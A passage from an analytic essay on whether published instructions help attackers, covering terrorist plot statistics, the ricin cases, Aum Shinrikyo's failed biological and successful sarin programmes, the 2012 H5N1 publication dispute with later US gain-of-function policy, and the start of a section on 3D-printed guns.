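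Jensen and colleagues found that an informant or a tip from a bystander reduced a plot's chance of success by more than 90 per cent. The success rate in their data fell from 48 per cent in the 1990s to 25 per cent in the most recent decade, while online instructions became far easier to find. Better policing could have outweighed any benefit from the instructions. The mix of plots also changed, with more aimed at killing or injuring at least four people.

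### Less able people may depend more on texts

Gill thought that people often go online because they lack some ability or knowledge. Corner found that lone plotters who learned online were less likely to have military experience, which is consistent with this. If experienced attackers seldom need a text, comparing them with its readers makes reading appear to reduce an attacker's ability, just as people who take swimming lessons may swim worse than people who don't.

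For example, suppose experienced attackers succeed 40 per cent of the time without any text, and beginners succeed 5 per cent of the time without one and 15 per cent with one. If only the beginners read the text, readers will succeed much less often than non-readers (15 against 40 per cent), even though the text tripled their chances. None of these datasets compares beginners who had the text with equally inexperienced people who did not, so none can measure how much the text helped.

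Teenagers involved in recent plots have been inexperienced and usually caught. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Generation Jihad*, Hacker (2025) examined 94 jihadist attacks and foiled plots in Europe between January 2022 and March 2025. The foiled plots involved 44 people under 18. Police stopped 30 of the 31 plots that included a minor (97 per cent), compared with 43 of the 63 that involved only adults (68 per cent).

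Hacker attributes the difference mainly to the minors' carelessness about secrecy. The suspects' online activity gave police their first lead in 70 per cent of the foiled plots involving minors and 42 per cent of those involving only adults. The real gap may be narrower, because the source of the lead is unknown in almost half of the adult cases. Among plots where the source is known, it was online activity in 21 of 22 involving minors and 18 of 22 involving only adults. But Hacker notes that authorities tend to announce leads from social media and keep others secret, so many of the unknown leads probably came from elsewhere.

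The minors also had less help. Islamic State members had coached the plotters online in 13 per cent of the foiled plots involving minors and 37 per cent of those involving only adults. Hacker gives no matching figure for the attacks that went ahead, so we cannot tell from the data whether online coaching improves the chance of success. Because police arrested the minors before they could act, nobody knows whether their weapons would have worked.

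Bombs made up about a fifth of the weapons the minors had in mind and almost a third of those in the adults' foiled plots. Yet 16 of the 21 attacks that went ahead were stabbings. Either the skill needed for a bombing or the greater risk of detection could explain why so few bomb plots were carried out.

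## Ricin pamphlets and Aum Shinrikyo

A few plotters have tried to use poison or disease instead of bombs and knives. Hardly anyone knows how to make such a weapon without reading about it, so a text found in one of these plotters' homes is more likely to have been used than a copy of the *Cookbook* found in a bomber's home.

### The Minnesota Patriots Council and Thomas Lavy

Ricin is a poison found in castor beans. In the early 1990s, American mail-order publishers sold pamphlets and books that described how to make it. The U.S. Department of Justice included two cases involving such literature in its 1997 study.

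In 1991 four members of the Patriots Council, a group of tax protesters in Minnesota, began making ricin using a process they had learned from a mail-order pamphlet. They were still deciding whether to attack tax officials, US marshals or local sheriffs when the FBI arrested them. In 1995 juries convicted all four, the first convictions under a 1989 law against biological weapons. The pamphlet probably gave the men an ability they had lacked, but the arrests came before anyone found out whether they could have killed with the ricin.

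In 1993, Canadian border officials found Thomas Lavy carrying ricin, four guns and $89,000 in cash, and sent him back to the United States because of the money. Investigators later found mail-order books that covered ricin in his cabin. Lavy killed himself before his trial, so no court established what he wanted the poison for or whether he had made it from the books.

The department calculated that Lavy had enough ricin to kill more than 32,000 people if each received a separate dose. Nobody could have delivered it that way, and counting doses leaves out the difficulty of carrying out an attack.

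### Ricin cases since 2000

In January 2003 British police found castor beans and handwritten poison recipes in a London flat, but laboratory tests found no ricin. Kamel Bourgass, who had copied out the recipes, stabbed a policeman to death when officers found him in Manchester. In 2018 German police arrested a Tunisian man in Cologne who had made ricin using instructions from the Internet. A foreign intelligence service had noticed his online purchases. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

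James Everett Dutschke and Shannon Richardson each mailed letters containing ricin to President Obama and other people in 2013, and Pascale Ferrier mailed them to President Trump and several Texas officials in 2020. Screeners intercepted the letters to the White House, and nobody died. All three senders were sentenced to 18 years or more in prison.

In July 2024, Axel Rudakubana, aged 17, murdered three girls with a knife at a dance class in Southport. He had made ricin at his home in Lancashire and owned an al-Qaeda training manual, but he apparently never tried to use the ricin.

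Ricin killed nobody in any of these cases. It can kill, and an assassin probably working for the Bulgarian secret service almost certainly used it to murder the dissident Georgi Markov in London in 1978. But the amateurs seldom got as far as exposing a target to it. Arrests ended the Minnesota and Cologne plots, screening stopped the most prominent letters, and Rudakubana chose another weapon.

These cases give the sceptics some support. Materials were not a major obstacle, and several people with no known scientific training made the poison, so the explicit knowledge in circulation was enough for that. The execution barrier stopped most of them, and a better pamphlet would not have hidden the Cologne man's purchases. The plots ended too early to show whether a better text would have made the poison more dangerous.

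### Aum Shinrikyo's money and scientists

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had time, money and trained staff, and the police hardly interfered with it for years. It began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio run by Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist who renamed himself Shoko Asahara. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it grew to about 4,000 members by 1989 and 10,000 in Japan by 1995, with some two dozen properties there and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Teaching material from the University of Pittsburgh cites an estimate that the cult was worth about $1.5 billion in March 1995.

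A lack of motive does not explain Aum's failures. Asahara at first taught that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed the parliamentary election of 1990, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. Members had already begun killing in 1989, when they murdered a man who wanted to leave and later a lawyer for members' families, his wife and their one-year-old son. About a dozen members of the inner circle committed most of the crimes themselves, which made it hard for any of them to back out.

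Some of Aum's weapons projects were fantasy. Members went to Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's papers on earthquake machines, and the cult bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. The chemical and biological programmes were more serious. Aum recruited scientists and engineers for them. Most were young and inexperienced, but they could read the published research in their fields. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

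### The biological programme

Aum made a serious attempt at only two biological weapons, botulinum toxin and anthrax. Both failed completely.

Aum Shinrikyo produced a large volume of what it believed to be botulinum toxin. Mice exposed to it showed no ill effects, and a member who fell into a tank of the liquid nearly drowned but did not get sick. In 1990 the cult released it anyway near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody fell ill, and the police did not notice the attacks.

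That autumn police arrested three of Aum's leaders for fraud in a land purchase. The others expected a raid and dismantled the weapons facilities. Asahara revived the work in 1992, apparently on a whim, and this time chose anthrax. When the cult released its product from one of its buildings in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Some birds and pets may have died, but the releases harmed no people, including members who accidentally inhaled the material. A second attempt at botulinum toxin in 1993 also failed.

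Bleek thinks the most likely explanation in both cases is that the cult never had bacteria that could do serious harm. Its anthrax was a strain that vets use as a vaccine. Aum could have tried to order bacteria from the collections that supply researchers, but it apparently feared that the police would trace the order. So the need for secrecy, part of the execution barrier, raised the materials barrier.

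Two members said they had known the anthrax was a vaccine strain and had planned to make it lethal by "genetic engineering". Relevant research had been published by then, but Bleek judged that the work was almost certainly beyond their abilities. This makes the case one of the clearest examples of people who could read about a technique but not carry it out.

The cult might have failed even with better bacteria. It let its cultures become contaminated and built poor equipment for spreading the product, and its members would probably have poisoned or infected themselves first. Bleek therefore calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough.

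### The sarin attacks

Aum had much more success with chemical weapons. On the night of 27 June 1994, members released sarin, a nerve agent, in Matsumoto, where judges were hearing a lawsuit against the cult. The attack killed eight people and harmed more than 500, according to *Aum Shinrikyo and weapons of mass destruction*. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000, according to Fox News' *Study*. Published totals for the two attacks differ slightly, partly because some victims died years later.

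The subway attack could have been much worse if the sarin had been purer. The cult had destroyed its stock that January, after a newspaper reported traces of sarin near one of its sites, and it made the new batch in a few days because Asahara expected a police raid. Police were raiding the cult's buildings across Japan within two days of the attack. Japan hanged Asahara and twelve followers in July 2018. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* (2018) described Aum as the first terrorist group to use chemical weapons successfully.

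One of the two programmes killed about 20 people and the other killed nobody. They make an unusually good comparison because they had the same leader and the same funding, and the police were slow to act against both.

### Danzig's explanation

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a research team that interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had apparently never questioned them in detail about the biological programme, because it had hurt nobody. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) is the second edition of the team's findings.

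Danzig attributed much of the difference between the two programmes to the kind of knowledge each needed. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said at the launch of the first edition, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Endo, a virologist, did not have that feel. In chemistry, Danzig said, a person with the right training can follow the recipe. Aum's chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry. The chemists also had an advantage besides skill, because the cult could buy the equipment and materials it needed for sarin on the open market.

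Danzig and colleagues also blamed the way the cult worked. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara. The police were "remarkably lax", but their occasional interventions made the cult shut the programmes down several times. Members also rushed, starting mass production of anthrax without any evidence that their strain was dangerous.

Danzig still did not find the history reassuring, because the cult kept returning to weapons that had failed and eventually succeeded with sarin. He compared the risk from cults with bizarre ideas to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but one is loaded. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, thought Aum's bungling had contributed about as much to its failures as the inherent difficulty of the task, and that a later group might be less inept.

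### Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a specialist in biological weapons at George Mason University, agrees that Aum lacked tacit knowledge, but she regards its troubles as typical. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argued that the same intangible factors held back both small programmes, such as Aum's and South Africa's, and much larger ones. She developed the argument in a 2014 book that also covers the American, Soviet and Iraqi programmes.

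She treats much tacit knowledge as belonging to a team whose members have worked together for years in one place, rather than to a gifted individual. It can be lost when the team moves. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of scholarly reviews of the book, mention that Aum lost skill this way when it moved its work from Tokyo to the Mount Fuji area for security. Secrecy therefore not only slows a group's purchases but also breaks up teams, keeps people from consulting each other, and prompts leaders to choose staff for loyalty instead of ability.

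If Danzig is right, a cult like Aum might have succeeded with an experienced bacteriologist and a few more years. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would instead expect the next secretive group to repeat most of Aum's mistakes, because she attributes them to secrecy.

The sarin attacks count against the strongest version of her view. The chemists worked in the same secretive, fearful organisation, under the same erratic leader, and still made a weapon that killed, so organisation alone cannot explain why the biologists failed. She could reply that living organisms are much less predictable than chemicals, so the same bad management does more damage in biology. That reply is plausible, but it makes skill with organisms a large part of the explanation, as Danzig does.

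Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who reviewed the book alongside Eden and colleagues, admired it but objected that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never defines success. The Soviet programme struggled for years to produce weapons an army could rely on, yet in 1979 one of its plants accidentally released anthrax that, Hymans wrote, might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the town. A group that only wants to kill many people doesn't need a weapon that is precise, predictable and safe for its own side, as an army does, so the failures of state programmes may make terrorism look harder than it is.

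Two other American cases suggest how much ordinary professional experience can matter. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh gave food poisoning to 751 people in Oregon, none of whom died. A nurse who ran the commune's medical services helped lead the plot. In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax to journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at an army laboratory. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and some scientists doubt the FBI's conclusion. If the FBI was right, one experienced man carried out a deadly anthrax attack, which Aum had failed to do despite spending millions. However, he also had access to dangerous bacteria at work, so obtaining materials was not a barrier for him.

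### The al-Qaeda memorandum of 1999

Aum's attack made American officials much more afraid of such weapons. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that within five or ten years terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In November 1997 the US Defense Secretary, William Cohen, used a bag of sugar as a prop on television to warn about anthrax.

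After the fall of the Taliban in 2001, the *Wall Street Journal* obtained a computer that al-Qaeda had used. It contained a memorandum dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, then second-in-command, to the military commander Mohammed Atef. Bergen's *The Osama bin Laden I Know* reproduces a passage in which Zawahiri wrote of chemical and biological weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy's repeated worry that people could make them simply, from easily available materials, had caught his interest.

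Around that time, al-Qaeda set up a biological weapons programme under Atef and Midhat Mursi, a chemist known as Abu Khabab, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan*. No biological attack is known to have resulted from it before the American-led invasion ended the work in Afghanistan.

The memorandum is good evidence because Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no public to impress. It is still one man's account, and he probably exaggerated, since al-Qaeda had reportedly tried to buy uranium earlier in the 1990s and anyone who followed the news in 1995 had heard of sarin. The warnings may have led al-Qaeda to start a project on weapons it had been only vaguely aware of.

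If so, publicity can give people the idea of a weapon without any of the skill. It affects motive, so more people try, or the same people try something different. Aum's interest in botulinum toxin began just as casually, when Asahara asked his disciples for the most potent poison and one of them named it.

After repeated failures, Asahara drew the opposite lesson from the same American warnings, deciding that the United States had deliberately exaggerated the danger to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek doubted that the United States had planned this, but the warnings may have had that effect anyway.

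Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group would have killed 20 people with a bomb, but after reading the warnings it works instead on a biological weapon with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths falls from 20 to 10, so the publicity saves lives on average. If better instructions then raise the chance to 1 in 100, the expected number rises to 100. The harm done by publicizing an alarming idea therefore depends heavily on whether groups can get the skill to carry it out.

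### What Aum's scientists did not know

Aum had scientists and a published literature to draw on, but its attempts at bioterrorism still failed. Sceptics can take this as proof that lack of knowledge is not what holds attackers back. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the cult's failure, despite its impressive resources and high motivation, as a sign of how difficult mass-casualty bioterrorism is. That inference is fair, but it does not explain why the task was difficult.

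Aum's biological weapons programme did not fail for lack of money, time or will. The police interrupted it but did not stop it. Getting harmful bacteria was a materials barrier that a group with better contacts might have got past. Most of the remaining difficulty was knowing how to recognise a useless culture, keep a culture uncontaminated and work with it safely. Aum's biologists seem to have lacked the tacit part of this knowledge. According to a George Mason University podcast summary (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers acquiring the necessary knowledge the main obstacle to biological weapons. She is often cited for reassurance, but she rejects the third step of the argument from history, that something other than knowledge stops attackers. Her reassurance rests on the claim that this knowledge is very hard to pass on and that new tools, including AI, demand new expertise.

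Because several problems were each enough to make Aum fail, any single text could also have done only so much to help. If the work had four independent steps and the cult had a one in ten chance of completing each, its overall chance of success would have been one in 10,000. A perfect manual for one step would have raised that only to one in 1,000, and observers would almost certainly have seen the same failure. A teacher who raised the chance at every step to one half would have raised the overall chance to one in 16.

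The ricin makers learned enough from pamphlets to make the poison, but the police or mail screeners then stopped most of them. Aum's biologists, by contrast, were very probably limited by a lack of knowledge, and the knowledge they needed most was not in anything they could read.

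## The 2012 papers on H5N1 influenza

Aum's biologists could read the published research but lacked the skill to grow a dangerous culture. In 2011 two leading influenza laboratories that had such skill wrote up experiments on a virus that might cause a pandemic. American officials had to decide how much of the work the public should be able to read.

H5N1 is a bird flu strain that has devastated flocks since 1997. It rarely infects people and almost never spreads between them, but by January 2012 it had killed 340 of the 577 people with confirmed infections, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each showed that an altered form of the virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. Until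 then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could gain that ability in any mammal.

### From the first review to publication

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, had paid for both studies. In 2006 it had asked an expert panel to set priorities for bird flu research, and the panel recommended work on how the virus might begin to spread between people. One member recalled that they gave close attention to laboratory safety but that misuse "didn't really surface", according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. Misuse became a public issue after Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011.

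By then Fouchier had a paper for *Science*, and Kawaoka had one for *Nature*. In October couriers took both manuscripts to members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board advises the US government on research that others could misuse, but it cannot give orders to journals. On 21 November it recommended that the journals print the conclusions and leave out the methods and data. It had never before advised withholding part of a paper.

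The vote was unanimous. In a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the members said that full details could help a person, organisation or government develop a similar virus, and that this harm outweighed the benefits of publishing. The government accepted the advice in December and promised to find a secure way to give the details to researchers who needed them.

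In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues suspended such experiments for 60 days, and they later extended the pause to a year. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 experts to Geneva, including the two lead researchers. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that the group wanted a longer pause and then full publication. The researchers had also made clear that the altered viruses did not necessarily kill ferrets, which some people had not understood. However, most of the participants were academic flu researchers, so their preference for openness was unsurprising.

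The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. Kawaoka's paper had worried the members less because his group had used a milder virus.

By March the members also had to choose between recommending full publication and none at all. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, had told them that export-control rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws ruled out any quick system for sharing the details selectively. Several members, including the acting chair, Paul Keim, said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

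Most of the reviewers thought that neither revised paper would enable misuse in the near term, but six thought that Fouchier's would. The majority also said that the authors should leave out any further information that would let somebody build a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals. The lack of attacks since then fits the majority's judgement, but it is poor evidence about the risk of publishing the kind of information they wanted left out.

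### Whether the details would help an attacker

The bioethicist Engel-Glatter collected the arguments from both sides in *Dual-use research and the H5N1 bird flu*. Michael Osterholm and David Relman, two of the board's members, argued that the full methods and results would make it easier for many scientists to make such a virus, since they would not have to guess at the steps. Arturo Casadevall, another member, had disliked the idea of censorship until the data persuaded him that the work was too easy to repeat.

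Fouchier and his colleagues replied that the methods were already in virology textbooks, so a person with bad intentions didn't need their paper. This answers only part of the objection. Someone can learn from a textbook how to alter a virus, but not which of a vast number of possible alterations will have the effect he wants. The paper's new information was which alterations worked, and a reader who had it could skip the failures. Judge Warren had worried about the same kind of help in 1979, when he wrote of steering a country past blind alleys.

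Even with the methods left out, an attacker would have learned that H5N1 could spread between mammals, because the board always meant the journals to report that finding. For a skilled group that had thought the project hopeless, this may have been the most encouraging fact in either paper.

### Tacit knowledge in virology

Engel-Glatter argued that the text would be of little use without practical skill. Fouchier said the work would require perhaps ten years of training and a well-equipped high-containment laboratory. The methods section of a journal article is short, and even friendly researchers who want to repeat a result commonly ask the authors for longer instructions or visit their laboratory to watch.

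Her best evidence comes from interviews by Kathleen Vogel, who studies the sociology of weapons, with members of the New York group that built a poliovirus from scratch in 2002. The group found the later handwork harder than the partly automated production of DNA. Virologists had been doing this handwork for more than 20 years, but it still gave experienced people trouble. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found something similar in the Soviet smallpox programme, where a substantial part of the organisation could not produce a workable weapon even with detailed protocols, expert staff and plenty of time.

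Christopher Chyba, a security scholar, had argued in 2006 that automation would bring such work within reach of people with basic scientific skills. Engel-Glatter objected that the new machines need specialists to run them, which is why universities have set up central facilities staffed by experts. But these facilities also weaken the objection, because a researcher who can send work to them does not need the specialists' skills, although the staff may ask what the work is for.

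Engel-Glatter concluded that withholding the methods would not reduce the threat of bioterrorism, because people without training could not use them and a skilled, well-funded team could manage without them. But she also accepted that withholding them would delay such a team significantly. A delay can matter a great deal to people working in secret, because every failed attempt risks discovery.

Engel-Glatter's division of readers into the unskilled and the expert also leaves out the people a text could help most. A microbiologist who has worked for years on another organism has much of the necessary laboratory skill but doesn't know influenza. A paper might turn an unmanageable project into a difficult one for such a person. Neither Engel-Glatter nor her opponents estimated how many such people there are, though the argument over whether a paper would let anyone do what they otherwise couldn't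 depends largely on that number.

Her argument, like Kenney's finding about manuals, is reassuring only as long as practical skill remains hard to teach. Laboratory trials have since tested whether AI systems can help teach it.

### The natural threat and the value of surveillance

David Morens and colleagues, among others, argued in 2012 that nature was the greater danger. Influenza viruses change constantly and in enormous numbers in nature, and the 1918 pandemic killed an estimated 50 million people. They thought withholding the methods from other laboratories would slow the research needed to prepare for a natural pandemic in order to guard against a much less likely crime.

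Experts disagreed about how deadly H5N1 was in nature. The official figures implied that it killed about 60 per cent of the people it infected, but Peter Palese, a virologist who favoured publication, thought this was too high because doctors counted only people sick enough to reach hospital. Other estimates ranged from 1 to 33 per cent, while Osterholm and a colleague defended a range of 30 to 80 per cent. A lower figure would make an attack with the virus less frightening, but it would equally weaken the argument from nature. Even the low estimates are worrying, since the 1918 virus killed only about 2.5 per cent of those infected.

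The natural risk from H5N1 is a reason to publish only if publication would also help reduce that risk, which depends on what health officials could do with the results. A large natural risk does not make an additional one acceptable, because any danger that publication adds is the same size however large the natural risk is.

UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012) quotes Keiji Fukuda of the WHO as saying that the results underscored the need to keep watching H5N1, and that full disclosure was preferable from a public health perspective. A majority of the board agreed in March, after seeing new, unpublished data on how the virus was changing in the field. They thought knowing which changes to look for might help officials assess new strains and choose vaccines.

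The dissenters doubted that this would happen soon. They said that a virus in the wild might not evolve as it had in the laboratory, and that laboratories that focused too much on the published changes could miss more important ones. In any case, existing surveillance could not have detected a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread. Osterholm and Relman added that many of the countries where H5N1 was common lacked the means to monitor it.

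There was also a diplomatic argument for openness, which applied even if nobody used the data. In 2011, after years of negotiation, the WHO's member states had agreed on rules for sharing flu viruses and the benefits of research on them. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, whose poultry farmers had suffered badly from H5N1, were likely to see redaction as the United States withholding what it had learned. If they had stopped sending samples in response, surveillance would have worsened. This was probably a stronger reason to publish than any immediate use for the results, although a working system of controlled access might have resolved much of the complaint.

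### Four other disputed papers

Scientists and officials had quarrelled over publications about viruses before 2012, and they did so again afterwards. Four papers or sets of papers come up most often:

- In 2001 an Australian team reported an engineered mousepox virus that could overcome vaccination in mice. Mousepox does not harm people, but critics worried that somebody might do the same to a related human virus.
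- In 2002 the New York group reported making poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, the first time anyone had built a disease-causing virus that way. Eckard Wimmer, its leader, later said that every method they used had been in print long before.
- In 2005 American scientists published the remaining genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus and a study of the virus, which they had reconstructed. The NSABB, then newly formed, recommended publication in full. Keim said in 2012 that he wished the board had had more time to think about it.
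- In 2018 a Canadian team described how it had built horsepox virus from DNA made to order. Horsepox is not a serious threat to people, but it is related to smallpox, which no longer exists in nature and which only two laboratories in the world officially hold.

The last three affect a different barrier from the *Cookbook* and Morland's article. Someone who can build a virus from its sequence no longer needs a sample, so here knowledge can replace the scarcest material. Aum's anthrax programme failed partly because the cult never obtained a dangerous strain. Companies that make DNA to order can restore some of the materials barrier by screening orders. Harvard Medical School advises its researchers that, by July 2027, anyone with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers who follow a new national screening policy.

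As of late 2026, no attack, failed attack or foiled plot is publicly known to have drawn on any of these publications or on the two H5N1 papers. A government weapons programme could have used them without anybody outside finding out.

### American rules since 2012

The US government responded to the dispute mainly by trying to identify dangerous experiments before anyone did them. Epstein (2025) describes the sequence in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. A policy issued in March 2012, during the board's second review, required federal agencies to look for seven kinds of risky experiment on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. In 2013 the health department added conditions for funding work like Fouchier's. One was that the virus must be able to arise naturally, so that scientists would not create a threat that would otherwise never exist.

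In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories involving anthrax and bird flu, the White House stopped funding certain experiments that might make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. The health department resumed such funding in December 2017 under a new review process. Reviewers considered only four projects in the next seven years. They approved two with changes, allowed a third without its riskiest part, and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Epstein thought that either the respondents had misunderstood the category or most of the research was not being reviewed.

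Research institutions had already prepared for a broader policy due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives pathogens new or stronger harmful properties, and called for a replacement policy. The White House missed the deadline for the replacement. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

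The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It forbids federal agencies to fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could result. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible and changing which species it infects. Work that might fall under the ban needs an independent review first. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. The ban does not cover privately funded work, and extending it to such work would need further legal action.

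The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Supporters had also not yet seen the ban in full operation. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH told researchers that projects already flagged under the 2025 order would stay paused until it had written its own rules. The 120-day deadline for agencies to write their rules passed on 17 November, but a week later Harvard Medical School was still advising its staff to watch for the guidance.

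None of these policies bans publication. The 2026 policy only suggests that journal editors consider stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous work. But a scientist who cannot get money for an experiment has no result to publish, so the rules have probably reduced the number of papers like Fouchier's. The years since 2012 therefore do not show what happens when scientists publish such work freely.

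### What 14 years without an attack can show

The absence of attacks does rule something out, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose that attacks using the H5N1 papers happen at random, at a constant average rate of *r* per year. The probability of seeing none in 14 years is then *e* to the power of −14*r*, where *e* is about 2.718. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, one looks for the value of *r* at which 14 empty years would have had only a 5 per cent chance. Because *e* to the power of −3 is almost exactly 0.05, the answer is

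*r* = 3/14 ≈ 0.21 per year,

or roughly one attack every five years. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and the result is the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate. Lower rates fit the record more easily:

| Average rate of attacks | Chance of none in 14 years |
|---|---|
| One a year | about 1 in a million |
| One in 5 years | 6% |
| One in 14 years | 37% |
| One in 50 years | 76% |
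| One in 100 years | 87% |
| One in 1,000 years | 99% |

The 14 years without an attack since 2012 rule out a rate of one every year or two, but they barely help distinguish between the lower rates, which are the ones people disagree about. If publication had doubled the rate from one attack in 100 years to one in 50, the chance of 14 years without an attack would have fallen only from 87 to 76 per cent. Somebody who thought the two rates equally likely in 2012 should now put the probability of the higher one at 47 per cent instead of 50.

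Adding the four other cases helps a little. Counted from publication, all five give about 92 years without a known attack, so the upper limit for each is 3/92, or one attack in about 31 years. Across the five cases, that still allows an attack about every six years. Adding the years together also assumes that the cases are independent and have the same rate, although the same few people could probably have used any of them.

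H5N1 has infected people since 1997 without causing a human pandemic, but hardly any virologist concludes that it never will. Those who called nature the greater danger would be the least likely to conclude this. Likewise, the absence of an attack based on the 2012 papers does not prove that the papers are harmless.

A constant rate is also a generous assumption, because few people have had both the ability and the wish to use the papers. Attackers cannot aim pandemic influenza, and it would kill their own supporters too, so it is useless for most political purposes. Engel-Glatter noted that simpler methods, such as contaminating food, would probably attract terrorists more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people could repeat the work without the papers and 5,000 could with them, and that one person in 10,000 would want to. Publication would then multiply the danger by five, raising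 the expected number of willing and able people from 0.1 to 0.5, but the most likely number of attackers would be zero in both cases.

The same example shows why the record is a poor guide to a future in which more people have the skill. If better teaching or simpler equipment enabled 500,000 people to do the work, the expected number willing to use it in an attack would be 50. Fourteen years without an attack mainly show that the few thousand influenza virologists who had the skill were not willing to commit mass murder.

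Some attempts may also have gone unnoticed. The Japanese police did not know about Aum's first biological attacks until years later. After the mass food poisoning in Oregon in 1984, health officials at first blamed restaurant workers, and they learned that the commune was responsible only when it fell apart a year later. Somebody who tried and failed to make a flu virus at home or after hours in a laboratory would leave even less trace. If only one attempt in three became known, the upper limit on attempts would rise from one in five years to about two in three years. A pandemic would almost certainly be noticed, but investigators might not be able to tell how it had started. Epstein wrote in 2025 that there was still no definitive evidence on whether the virus behind COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory.

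Technology has also changed during the 14 years, so the early years are weaker evidence about the present. Suppose the rate of attacks had doubled every four years as equipment and instruction improved. Most of the expected attacks would then fall in the most recent years, and the 95 per cent upper limit on today's rate would be about 0.57 a year, or more than one every two years. The record therefore puts a looser limit on the rate in 2026 than on the average rate for the whole period, though the true rate may be far below either limit.

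As in Righetti's model, even a rate too low to show up in 14 years could matter, because a single release could kill so many people. If a deliberate release killed as many as the 1918 pandemic, about 50 million, and the chance of one were 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected toll would be 50,000 deaths a year. It would take 3,000 years without a release to lower the upper limit on the rate to 1 in 1,000. The H5N1 papers might account for very little of this risk, since nobody knows whether the altered viruses would spread between people. If they accounted for a hundredth of it, that would be 500 expected deaths a year, to be weighed against the lives that better preparation for a natural pandemic might save.

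## Printed guns and software exploits, where use followed publication

Few people could have repeated the H5N1 experiments, and even fewer would have wanted to. But anyone with a few hundred dollars can buy a 3D printer, and anyone with a computer can run a program that breaks into other computers. Because the materials for printed guns and software exploits are so cheap, any effect of published knowledge should be easier to see.

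### Gun designs since 2013

On 5 May 2013, Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, released the files for the Liberator, a pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days, according to *Printing Terror*, a study of far-right extremists and printed guns. The US State Department soon made Wilson's group take the files down, but copies stayed online. Two British journalists printed the parts and carried them onto a Eurostar train, and commentators warned of hijackings and assassinations.

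The Liberator was a poor weapon. Testers concluded that it could hurt the shooter as well as the target, according to *Investigating the availability of 3D-printed firearm designs on the clear web*. For *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms*, Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues (2024) collected 186 cases of illicit printed guns and gun parts from between 2014 and August 2023, mostly from news and police reports. They found fewer than ten cases a year until 2020 and then a steep rise.

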